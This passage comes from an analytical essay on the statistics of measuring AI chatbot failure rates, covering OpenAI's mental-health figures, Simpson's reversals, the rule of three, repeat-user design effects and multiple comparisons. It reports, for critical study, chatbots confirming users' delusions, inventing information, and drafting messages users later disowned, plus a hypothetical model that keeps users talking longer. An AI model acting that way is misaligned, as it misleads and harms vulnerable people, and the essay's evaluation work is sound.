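The experiments so far used invented people. The main figures on real users in distress come from AI companies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Another estimate put the share who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT at 0.15% also, and the two groups overlap. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month (Windows Central, *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*). 0.15% of that is about 1.2 million people a week.

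These 1.2 million people showed signs of being in danger. The figure doesn't measure how well ChatGPT answered them or how many asked it for help. Windows Central makes a similar mistake with the 0.07% of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It describes them as 560,000 people who turn to the chatbot for mental health help, but OpenAI counted users whose messages showed these signs, whatever they wanted from the conversation.

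OpenAI measured the quality of replies separately, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each problem. The table shows how often an automated grader found that the reply met OpenAI's standards.

| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

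OpenAI measured the 9% failure rate for self-harm on conversations it deliberately chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, so the rate does not show that 108,000 (9%) of the 1.2 million people got a bad reply each week. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI says it built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

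OpenAI estimates that, in ordinary use, the October update reduced substandard replies by 65% in conversations about mental health and self-harm, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It doesn't give the original rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. For a person in crisis, the remaining rate matters more than the percentage improvement.

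Williams and colleagues found that 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies gave unsafe help on self-harm. OpenAI estimated in October that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If all the unsafe replies went to those messages, their failure rate would be 3.7 / 50, or 7.4%. This is a rough upper limit, calculated as in the first section.

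This calculation is rough because it combines figures from different months and different samples of users. It also counts only replies that broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm, not those that were merely cold or unhelpful. The 0.05% is uncertain too, because OpenAI explains that a detector for such rare messages must produce some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. If many of the 50 messages were false alarms, the group in real danger would be smaller and its maximum possible failure rate would be higher.

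Clinicians don't fully agree on what counts as a bad reply. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. An automated grader may be more consistent, but its consistency wouldn't show which clinicians were right when they disagreed.

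OpenAI has since added other protections. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI announced a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. In September 2026, it claimed that GPT-6 Astra was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. That would help with failures like the one in Aisha's case, but only if the conversation contains enough context for the model to notice the danger.

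### Harmful conversations that users like

Anthropic has studied a less obvious kind of harm, in which a chatbot gradually takes over someone's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the risk in the rest from "none" to "severe".

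According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 their value judgements, and one in 6,000 their actions. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

Only the first of these figures is close to a failure rate, because a "severe" rating for beliefs describes something Claude did, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. For values and actions, the rating describes what the user did, such as relying on Claude for every moral judgement, which might happen even if each of Claude's replies was reasonable.

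The risk varied by topic and rose with the user's vulnerability. About 40% of all conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

The link with vulnerability doesn't show that Claude treated vulnerable people differently. Someone who believes the government is following him may count as vulnerable because of that belief, and Claude can confirm a delusion only if the user has one. If Claude agreed equally readily with everyone, its agreement would still harm people with delusions the most. To test whether Claude treats vulnerable people differently, researchers would need a controlled comparison like the one Poole-Dayan and colleagues attempted.

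The severe rates also depend heavily on the grader's precision. On the conversations that people had labelled, over 95% of Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating. On a four-level scale, a grader could reach that figure while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". About one conversation in 245 had moderate potential to distort beliefs. If the grader had wrongly rated a tenth of these as "severe", those mistakes would account for more than half of the severe cases. Severe cases could also be undercounted, because the grader may have rated some conversations too low and the first filter missed about 10% of the relevant ones.

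Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by sending a confrontational message or ending a relationship. In 0.018%, they had acted in a way that didn't seem to reflect their values, and some said that a message Claude had drafted for them "wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice don't always return to say so.

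User ratings would not have exposed the problem. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs, but people who had taken on false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

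## When does a change in the mix of users reverse a comparison?

A new model can fail every group of users less often than the old model did and still have a higher overall failure rate. This happens when a larger share of its users come from a group that both models fail often. Statisticians call this a Simpson's reversal, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* traces the idea to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Yule in 1903.

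### A better model with a higher failure rate

Suppose 98% of conversations with the old model belong to a common slice, where it fails 0.02% of the time. The other 2% belong to a rare slice, where it fails 2% of the time. The new model lowers these rates to 0.01% and 1.5%, but by the time anyone measures them, the rare slice has grown to 5% of use. In a million conversations with each model, the numbers are:

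| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the common slice | 980,000 | 950,000 |
| Failures in the common slice | 196 | 95 |
| Conversations in the rare slice | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Failures in the rare slice | 400 | 750 |
| All failures | 596 | 845 |
| Overall failure rate | 0.0596% | 0.0845% |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the new model is less safe and might ask to restore the old one, which would raise the failure rate for both groups. With the old mix of users, the new model's overall rate would be 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 1.5% = 0.0398%, a third lower than the old model's.

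The comparison reverses only when the rare slice exceeds about 3.3% of use, where the new model's overall failure rate passes the old model's 0.0596%. This small shift in the mix is enough because the new model fails 150 times as often in the rare slice as in the common one.

### Why a shared mix rules this out

Let aᵢ be the new model's failure rate in slice i and bᵢ the old model's, and average both over the same slice shares wᵢ. The difference between the overall rates is

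Σ wᵢaᵢ − Σ wᵢbᵢ = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

If the new model is better in every slice, each aᵢ − bᵢ is negative. The shares are never negative and add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these differences. It is therefore also negative and lies between the smallest and largest of them. In the example, the new model's overall failure rate is 0.01 to 0.5 percentage points lower than the old model's on any mix, as long as the mix is the same for both.

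Decision theory has a similar rule. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016) retells L. J. Savage's story about a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. If he would buy it whichever candidate wins, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Pearl's blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2016), adds the condition that the action must not change the sizes of the subpopulations. The purchase meets this condition because it doesn't affect who wins the election, but releasing a model may violate it by changing who uses the model.

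Two models given the same test can still be scored on different mixes of cases. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts accuracy, which divides by the number of cases in the test, with precision, which divides by the number of cases the model flagged and so depends on the model. The same problem arises if testers report the percentage of bad answers among the prompts a model agreed to answer, because models may refuse different prompts.

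Suppose two models each receive 1,000 easy prompts and 1,000 hard ones. The first answers 900 easy prompts, 90 of them badly, and 100 hard prompts, 50 of them badly. The second answers 100 easy prompts, 5 of them badly, and 900 hard prompts, 360 of them badly. The second model has a lower rate of bad answers on both easy prompts (5% against 10%) and hard ones (40% against 50%). Yet 36.5% of all its answers are bad, compared with 14% for the first. Dividing the number of bad answers by all prompts received, including refused ones, removes the reversal. The second model gives far fewer bad answers to easy prompts but far more to hard ones, because it refuses so few of the hard ones.

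### When each model is better for someone

Often neither model wins every slice. Suppose model A fails 0.01% of the time in the common slice and 5% in the rare one, while model B fails 0.05% and 1% of the time. If w is the rare slice's share, the two overall rates are equal when

0.01(1 − w) + 5w = 0.05(1 − w) + w

which gives w = 0.04 / 4.04, or about 1%.

| Rare slice's share | Model A | Model B |
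|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.035% | 0.055% |
| 1% | 0.060% | 0.060% |
| 2% | 0.110% | 0.069% |
| 5% | 0.260% | 0.098% |

If c is A's advantage in the common slice and d is B's advantage in the rare one, B overtakes A overall when the rare slice's share of users exceeds c / (c + d). The larger B's advantage in the rare slice, the smaller the share needed to reverse the ranking.

When model A does better with most users and model B does better with a rare group, putting both models on the same mix of users doesn't settle which to choose. This is not a Simpson's reversal, because each model is better for one of the groups. A company with almost no users in the rare group has good reason to prefer A, and a company that serves mainly those users has good reason to prefer B. Someone who has to choose one model for both groups must decide how to weigh their interests, and anyone who relies on the average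 has implicitly decided to count every conversation equally.

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) gives a real example from a benchmark that asks models to lay out information in a prescribed format. Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral leads by 62.5% to 62%, but Llama leads if fewer than 47% of the questions are hard. Both models are long out of date, but the example shows that a half-point lead can mean little when nobody has a reason for the benchmark's balance of easy and hard questions.

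Binette and Reiter recommend that evaluators define what they are trying to estimate, as guidelines for clinical trials require. This means stating which population the result should cover, how the data were collected, what counts as success and how individual results are combined. If the population is "hospital staff in Kenya", a ranking based on worldwide traffic covers the wrong population.

### Standardising, and splitting up a change

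Evaluators can compare models measured on different mixes of users by standardising the failure rates. They sort each model's conversations into the same slices, calculate the failure rate in each slice, and take a weighted average of those rates, using the same agreed weights for every model. Demographers do this with age groups when they compare death rates in a country with a young population and one with an old population.

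The right mix of users for comparing two models depends on the question. Last year's mix shows how the new model would have performed for last year's users, and today's mix shows how the old model would perform for today's users. A hospital choosing a model should use the mix it expects among its own staff. If one model has a lower failure rate in every group, the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead. Otherwise, the choice can change which model has the lower overall failure rate. Developers who publish the failure rate for each group let readers calculate the overall rate for their own mix.

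Testers can also standardise by giving both models the same conversations. This works even for slices nobody has named. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this when researchers replay one sample with several models. Using a substitute sample such as WildChat also compares models on the same mix, but it isn't the mix of their own users.

Slice rates also make it possible to split a change in the overall rate into a part due to the model and a part due to the mix. For the first example, the four possible combinations are:

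| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.0596% | 0.1190% |
| New model | 0.0398% | 0.0845% |

The overall failure rate rises by 0.0249 percentage points. If we change the model first and then the mix, the model contributes −0.0198 points and the mix +0.0447. If we change the mix first, the model contributes −0.0345 points and the mix +0.0594. Both pairs add up to the same total, but the new model's contribution is larger in the second because its improvement in the rare slice then applies to more conversations. Analysts often average the two, which here gives about −0.027 points for the model and +0.052 for the mix.

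The accuracy of the split depends on how the users are sliced. If newcomers to the rare slice ask harder questions than the people already in it, the slice's failure rate goes up, and the calculation attributes the increase to the model when a change in users caused it.

The harassment figures from Williams and colleagues show how hard it can be to separate a change in the model from a change in its users. Their forecast for GPT-5.4, based on older conversations, was 19.5 failures per 100,000 replies below GPT-5.2's measured rate, but GPT-5.4's measured rate was 26.9 above the forecast. If the simulation was accurate, the model improved and a change in users more than cancelled the gain, which would look much like a Simpson's reversal. However, the 26.9 also includes any error in the simulation, so the model may not have improved. Outsiders can't tell which happened without each user group's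 failure rates for both models in real use.

### Which figure answers the question?

The overall figure is sometimes the right one to use, as Simpson's own paper shows. He used the same numbers for two examples. In the first, a treatment is associated with better survival among men and among women, but not among all patients together. The sensible conclusion is that the treatment helps. In the second, a baby has dirtied some of the cards in a pack. Colour is associated with being a court card among the dirty cards and among the clean ones, but not in the whole pack. The way to find out whether red cards are more likely to be court cards is to count the whole pack, because the dirt is irrelevant.

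Since the numbers are identical, no calculation on them can show which reading is right. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) describes a growing view that the choice depends on causes rather than statistics. Under Pearl's approach, analysts should compare within slices when the feature that defines the slices influences both who gets which treatment and the outcome, provided the treatment doesn't influence that feature.

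A well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments meets these conditions. Treatment A, which included open surgery, succeeded more often than treatment B for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%). Doctors had used A mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. Stone size was fixed before treatment and affected both the doctor's choice and the outcome, so the figures for each size are the better guide to which treatment works better.

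A user's first language plays the same part in a comparison of two chatbots. It can affect which model someone uses, for example if the new one launches in more countries, and it can affect the risk of failure, but the choice of model doesn't change the user's first language. If the slices in the first example are languages, the new model is better and the overall rates are misleading.

The numbers in that example could also arise if the rare slice were conversations of more than 50 messages, the users were the same people as before, and the new model tended to keep them talking. The new model would still fail less often than the old one in both short and long conversations, but it would turn many short conversations into long ones, where failures are more common. Switching models would then cause the rise from 596 to 845 failures per million conversations. Standardising to the old mix would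 hide this harm, because it assumes that conversations stayed as short as they were with the old model.

Pearl, in *Lord's Paradox Revisited*, draws the same distinction in a puzzle about whether girls and boys gain different amounts of weight. One statistician compares the average gain of all the girls with that of all the boys, which measures the total effect of sex. The other adjusts for initial weight, which sex also influences, and so measures only the direct effect. Both calculations are correct, and the right one to use depends on the question. A developer deciding whether to release the talkative model needs the total effect, while an engineer checking whether it handles long conversations better needs the slice figures.

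The combined figure is also enough for anyone who only needs to know how many failures to expect, whatever caused them.

### When the model changes who uses it

People may start using a model because it serves them better than the old one. Suppose the old model's million conversations continue with the new model, and its improvement in the rare slice attracts about 31,600 more conversations there. The rare slice then makes up 5% of use, as in the earlier example. Failures in the original conversations fall from 596 to 398, but the new users' conversations add about 474. The total is 872 failures, an overall rate of 0.0845%.

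Whether attracting the newcomers did harm depends on what they would have done otherwise, which neither overall rate measures. If they had been using another chatbot that failed them 3% of the time, switching halved their failures. If they had been asking a pharmacist who was nearly always right, most of the 474 failures would not have happened otherwise. To find out, researchers would have to follow the newcomers from before they switched, which they can't do with only the new model's conversation logs.

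The opposite case is more worrying, because a developer could mistake it for success. Suppose a new model raises the failure rate from 0.02% to 0.03% in the common slice and from 2% to 3% in the rare one. Many people in the rare slice stop using it, and their share of use falls from 2% to 0.5%. The overall failure rate then drops from 0.0596% to about 0.0449%, whereas with the old mix it would have risen to 0.0894%. The new model fails 50% more often in both slices, but its published rate is about a quarter lower because the mix of users changed.

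A randomised trial can separate the model's effect from the change in users. The developer assigns existing users to the old or new model at random, so both groups start with about the same mix. It then counts results for everyone assigned, including those who stop using the product. If it compared only later conversations, the mix could differ again, because more people may stop using one model than the other.

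### A gain in one slice and a loss in another

*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) tested whether training a language model to be fairer about gender changes how it treats other characteristics. It found improvements overall but losses in one kind of question, and compared the result to Simpson's paradox. The study used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. About half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The others give enough information to identify the right person. For example, a question might ask which of two people is a good preschool teacher, either with or without details of their experience and reviews.

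The researchers trained three models on gender questions and tested them on nine characteristics, including age, race and disability. All three models improved in overall accuracy on every characteristic, but they became less accurate on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. The table shows the changes in accuracy for physical appearance, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the published results using the formula for a ranking flip.

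| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions | All questions | Ambiguous share at which the overall gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 | 78% |

Scores improved on one kind of question and declined on the other. These changes partly cancelled out in the average, and the larger one determined whether the average rose or fell. This is not a Simpson's reversal, which would require scores on both kinds of question to get worse while the overall score improved, or both to improve while the overall score got worse.

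The mix changed slightly because Paraschou and colleagues calculated accuracy only over valid responses, and Mistral gave more of those after training. Responses to ambiguous questions fell from 51.5% to 50.0% of its valid responses about appearance. But splitting the change as above gives +6.53 points from the model and only −0.08 points from the mix.

The loss still matters because Mistral's error rate on ambiguous appearance questions doubled, from about 11% to 22%, so it more often picked a person without a basis for doing so. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether these guesses followed the stereotype. The result for Qwen is weaker, since its decline amounts to 19 of 788 questions, and the table that reports it gives an impossible p-value of 1.611 for another result. The models were also trained and tested on questions in a similar format, so some of the changes may reflect how they learned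 to handle that format.

### A ranking that turns upside down in part of the data

The second case concerns thousands of models. Researchers have often found that image classifiers that do well on data like their training data also do well on data from a new source, such as another hospital. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the new data where models do worse the better they do on data like their training data.

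In their most striking example, the researchers trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training X-rays came from four collections, and the new data were 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on the familiar X-rays had a correlation of 0.85 with accuracy on the new ones. The researchers then used an optimisation method to search for subsets of the new X-rays that would make this correlation as low as possible. The correlation was −0.83 on a selected 50,000 X-rays and −0.99 on a selected 30,000, where the ranking of the models was almost exactly reversed.

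A search like this would probably find something even in noise. To guard against that, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset using some of the models and calculated the final correlations with others. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation. The reversal also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used models with different architectures. Vision-language models that had not been trained for the task didn't show the reversal. The researchers don't take this as proof of robustness, since those models may have seen the data before.

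This is cancellation too. Every model faced the same 71,433 X-rays, so the mix was fixed. If models with higher accuracy on familiar data had tended to do worse on both the selected X-rays and the remaining ones, they would also have tended to do worse on the whole set. They did better on the whole set, so their advantage on the rest must have outweighed their disadvantage on the selected part. (The argument is exact for plain accuracy. The study's correlations use a transformed scale, on which it holds approximately.)

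Even without a true reversal, a hospital that picks the model with the best average could be choosing one that does worse for many of its patients. In the study, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, and on those with an enlarged central chest area. These models may have relied on clues that work in one hospital but not in another, such as irrelevant markings on the X-rays.

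MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the university's account of the study, goes further, quoting Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. That range matches the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or below, from 6% of a set of sketches to 75% of the chest X-rays. But a correlation of −0.3 shows only that better models had a modest tendency to do worse on those subsets, not that the best model came last.

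## How much testing does a claim about a small group need?

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails a group less than 0.1% of the time, testers need about 3,000 independent conversations from that group with no failures. The language tests described earlier used 75 and 600 prompts per language. A random sample of all conversations would have to be very large to include 3,000 from a small group. Even then, if those 3,000 come from a handful of people, they can provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

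### The chance of missing a failing group

Suppose a group accounts for a share w of all conversations, and the model fails in a fraction q of the group's conversations. A random conversation then has a probability of w × q of being a failure from this group. The chance that n independent conversations contain no such failure is

(1 − wq)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nwq)

The exponent, nwq, is the number of failures from the group that testers should expect in the sample. If they expect one, the chance of seeing none is e⁻¹, or 37%. If they expect three, it is 5%.

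If a group makes up one conversation in 100,000 and the model fails it every time, a sample of 100,000 conversations will contain one failure on average, but 37% of such samples will contain none. Reducing the chance of seeing none to 5% takes about 300,000 conversations. For a given sample size, this chance depends only on the group's share of conversations multiplied by its failure rate, so a group ten times as large that the model fails a tenth as often is just as easy to miss.

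A single failure from a small group doesn't reveal that the group has a high failure rate. If the overall rate is 10 per 100,000, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten failures, and the one from the small group may not stand out. Testers usually need to see several similar failures before they suspect a pattern.

OpenAI's 0.003% threshold for new types of misbehaviour takes this into account, because it requires ten examples in a sample of about 700,000 replies. Williams and colleagues accepted a 5% risk of missing something and divided it equally among up to ten new types, leaving 0.5% for each. A behaviour expected to occur 20 times in the sample has a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, and 20 out of 700,000 is 0.00286%. If one example had been enough and the whole 5% had applied to one type, the threshold would have been 3 / 700,000, or about 0.0004%.

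A group that receives 0.1% of replies and has a failure rate of 3% is exactly at the rounded threshold, since 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.003%. The sample would contain about 700 replies to this group, 21 of them failures. At a failure rate of 2%, the group would fall below the threshold. The audit also looked only for new types of misbehaviour. If a model lied about its tools in a familiar way, but only to one small group, the overall rate for that category would rise only slightly.

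### What a clean test proves

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which Kaur (2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). Kaur gives the bound as 0.57% for a model with no failures on AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts. The bound is 3.9% for the test in which Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests.

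Readers can't use the formula if a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials. There may also have been some failures, because four in 1,000 rounds to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about developers' published safety results.

The bound applies only to the kind of cases the testers sampled. Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no failures on such prompts does not bound the failure rate in ordinary conversations, unless there is reason to think the model behaves similarly in both.

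Suppose a company wants to claim that its model fails less than 0.1% of the time in each of 50 languages. The exact formula requires 2,995 trials per language with no failures, or about 150,000 trials in total. But each language has its own 5% risk of passing when it shouldn't. If the true failure rate were just over 0.1% in all 50, there would be a 92% chance that at least one language passed by luck, and on average two or three would.

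To be 95% confident that all 50 bounds hold at once, the company can divide the 5% risk of error by 50, as OpenAI divided its risk among ten types. Each language then has a 0.1% risk of error and needs about 6,905 trials without a failure (ln(0.001) / ln(0.999)), for a total of about 345,000. This stricter standard requires only 2.3 times as many trials because the number of trials is proportional to the logarithm of the permitted risk.

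These totals also assume that no failures occur. Even if the true rate in every language were 0.01%, a tenth of the rate the company claims, about 13 of the 50 languages would show at least one failure in 2,995 trials. A language with one failure needs about 4,740 trials for the same 95% bound, and one with two failures needs about 6,300. The company should choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures before it starts testing. If it keeps testing each language until the result looks good, the bound no longer has 95% confidence.

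Claims about improvement need still more data. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Comparing two models this way in 50 languages would take about 368,000 prompts. A small test with no failures can't replace this comparison. The chance of seeing no failures in 520 prompts is 59% if the true rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%, so that result is only slight evidence for the lower rate.

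### Random and stratified samples

A random sample draws cases from each group in proportion to its share of use, while a stratified sample lets testers decide how many to draw from each group. Setting a bound of 0.1% on one group's failure rate takes roughly 3,000 cases from that group. The table shows how many conversations each method needs to supply them.

| Group's share of use | Random sample of all conversations | Sample from the group itself |
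|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| 1% | 300,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3 million | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |

A stratified sample overrepresents small groups, so its plain average is not the overall failure rate. To get the overall rate, testers have to calculate each group's rate and weight it by the group's real share of users, using the formula from the first section.

Oversampling a small group doesn't have to make the overall estimate worse. In the earlier example, the small group accounts for 1% of conversations and has a failure rate of 0.5%, while the rest fail at a rate of 0.005%. A random sample of 100,000 conversations includes about 1,000 from the small group. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically misses by chance, is 0.22 percentage points for that group's rate. If the testers instead take 50,000 conversations from each part, the group's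 standard error falls to 0.03 points, while the standard error of the overall rate stays at about 3 per 100,000. The large group's sample is cut by about half, but its failures are so rare that the estimate of its rate remains fairly precise.

Williams and colleagues propose something similar as future work for very rare failures. They point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. By the formula above, the chance of missing it is 90%. They suggest oversampling situations where misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

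Stratified sampling requires a way to identify the group's conversations, and small identification errors can badly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose a group accounts for 0.1% of conversations, and a program finds all of them but also wrongly selects 1% of everyone else's. About 91% of the conversations it selects will then come from outside the group. If the model fails the group 5% of the time and almost never fails anyone else, the measured failure rate will be about 0.5%.

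### Many conversations from few people

The calculations so far treat every conversation as independent. If one person supplies 20 conversations in the same dialect about the same software, the last 19 may add little new information. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of conversations per user. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in failures that lies between users. It is 0 if knowing who the user is doesn't help predict whether a conversation will fail, and 1 if each user's conversations either all fail or all succeed.

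Suppose testers collect 3,000 conversations without a failure from 150 members of a small group, 20 from each. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample is about 1,030. If ρ is 1, the effective sample is 150, one for each person. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 conversations were independent.

In the first section's extreme case of concentrated failures, one user in 10,000 met a failure in every conversation. A sample of 100,000 conversations drawn one at a time from the whole population would almost certainly contain some of these failures. If the 100,000 conversations instead came from 5,000 users with 20 conversations each, the chance of missing every affected user would be 61%.

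Real chat logs contain many repeat users. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people stop using a chatbot after it refuses a request, and treated each internet address as one user. In the largest set of conversations, 92.9% came from an address that appeared more than once. In another set, with 29,936 conversations from 10,130 users, accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large. This increase is for the effect of refusals, so it can't be applied directly to failure rates, but it shows that the simple formula can greatly underestimate the effect of repeat users. With an average of three conversations per user, the formula gives an increase by a factor of at most about 1.7. It assumes that every user has the same number of conversations, so a few very heavy users probably explain much of the difference.

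Repeating the same prompt causes a similar loss of information. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people AI models name in their answers, collected about 20 responses per prompt and measured a correlation (ρ) of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. Its 2,400 responses gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. More repeats would not have helped much, because the effective number of responses per prompt cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about four here. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that this limit ranged from 1.04 to 3.13 for AI models grading the same item repeatedly.

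Replies within one conversation also tend to resemble one another. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analysed 202 conversations and found that treating their turns as independent produced substantially more false findings. Checks on a grader can have the same problem, since the grader may interpret one person's writing more accurately than another's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that even a design effect of 1.5 makes the confidence interval about 22.5% wider.

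The effective sample size is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the formula for an exact confidence interval, which needs a whole number of independent trials. A model that gives each user their own failure rate, such as the beta-binomial, is better. Counting users instead of conversations is cruder but safe. If none of 150 randomly chosen members of a group encountered a failure, testers can be 95% confident that at most about 2% of the group would encounter one over a similar number of conversations.

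### False alarms when testers compare many groups

Testers often call a difference statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there is no real difference. If testers compare 120 groups with a baseline, about six comparisons will have p-values below 0.05 by luck, even if the model fails equally often in every group. The chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8% if the comparisons are independent.

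The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004.

CrowdStrike tested 120 descriptions, and its result for DeepSeek-R1's code for a client in Tibet falls far short of the 0.0004 threshold. With 250 independent replies each for Tibet and the baseline, the standard error of the difference between Tibet's 27.2% and the baseline's 19% is about 3.8 percentage points. The 8.2-point difference is then 2.2 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be moderate evidence if Tibet had been the only comparison.

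The 27.2% rate is also not much higher than the highest rate that chance alone would produce. If all 120 descriptions had a true rate of 19% and each were tested with 250 replies, the highest measured rate would typically be about 25%.

The calculation assumes a baseline sample size because CrowdStrike doesn't report one. If its researchers combined several harmless descriptions, they could have measured the 19% more precisely. But even if they knew that rate exactly, the p-value would be about 0.001, still above the corrected threshold. CrowdStrike doesn't name the test behind its claims of statistical significance or mention a correction for multiple comparisons.

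It also doesn't say whether it compared results task by task. Some of the 50 coding tasks were presumably harder than others. Comparing the Tibetan and baseline replies within each task would remove that source of variation and could make the evidence stronger. *Who Gets Named* notes the same advantage when several models answer the same prompts. But if Tibet had a large effect on a few tasks and none on the rest, 50 tasks would be a small basis for a claim about coding in general.

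CrowdStrike's data may contain stronger evidence. The researchers combined eight political or geographical phrases with various kinds of client, so they could pool all the replies that mention Tibet. If ten kinds of client supplied 2,500 replies in total, and there were also 2,500 baseline replies, an increase from 19% to 23% would have a p-value of about 0.0005, well below the corrected threshold of about 0.006 for comparing eight phrases. CrowdStrike's broader claim about politically sensitive clients may rest on an analysis like this, but the published numbers don't include one.

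Researchers can also check a suspicious result by collecting new data to test that group alone. If the true rates are 19% and 27.2%, about 410 new replies on each side of the comparison would give an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual significance threshold. The new test needs no correction for 120 comparisons because it involves only one.

A strict correction makes real harm to a small group harder to detect, and small groups already have the least data. A looser threshold makes sense for the first screening, as long as the testers repeat the test before they announce a finding, when a false alarm takes only a few hundred more replies to check and a missed problem leaves people with a model that fails them.

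### Borrowing information from other groups

Many groups will never have thousands of conversations to test. Partial pooling improves estimates for these groups by combining their results with those of other groups. The less data a group has, the more its estimate moves towards the average across groups.

In a simple version for languages, testers add the same imaginary data to each language's results. Suppose the average failure rate is 1%, and the variation between languages justifies adding 300 imaginary conversations with three failures. A language with k failures in n conversations then gets an estimated rate of (k + 3) / (n + 300).

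| Failures | Measured rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 40 of 1,000 | 4% | 3.3% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 3.7% |

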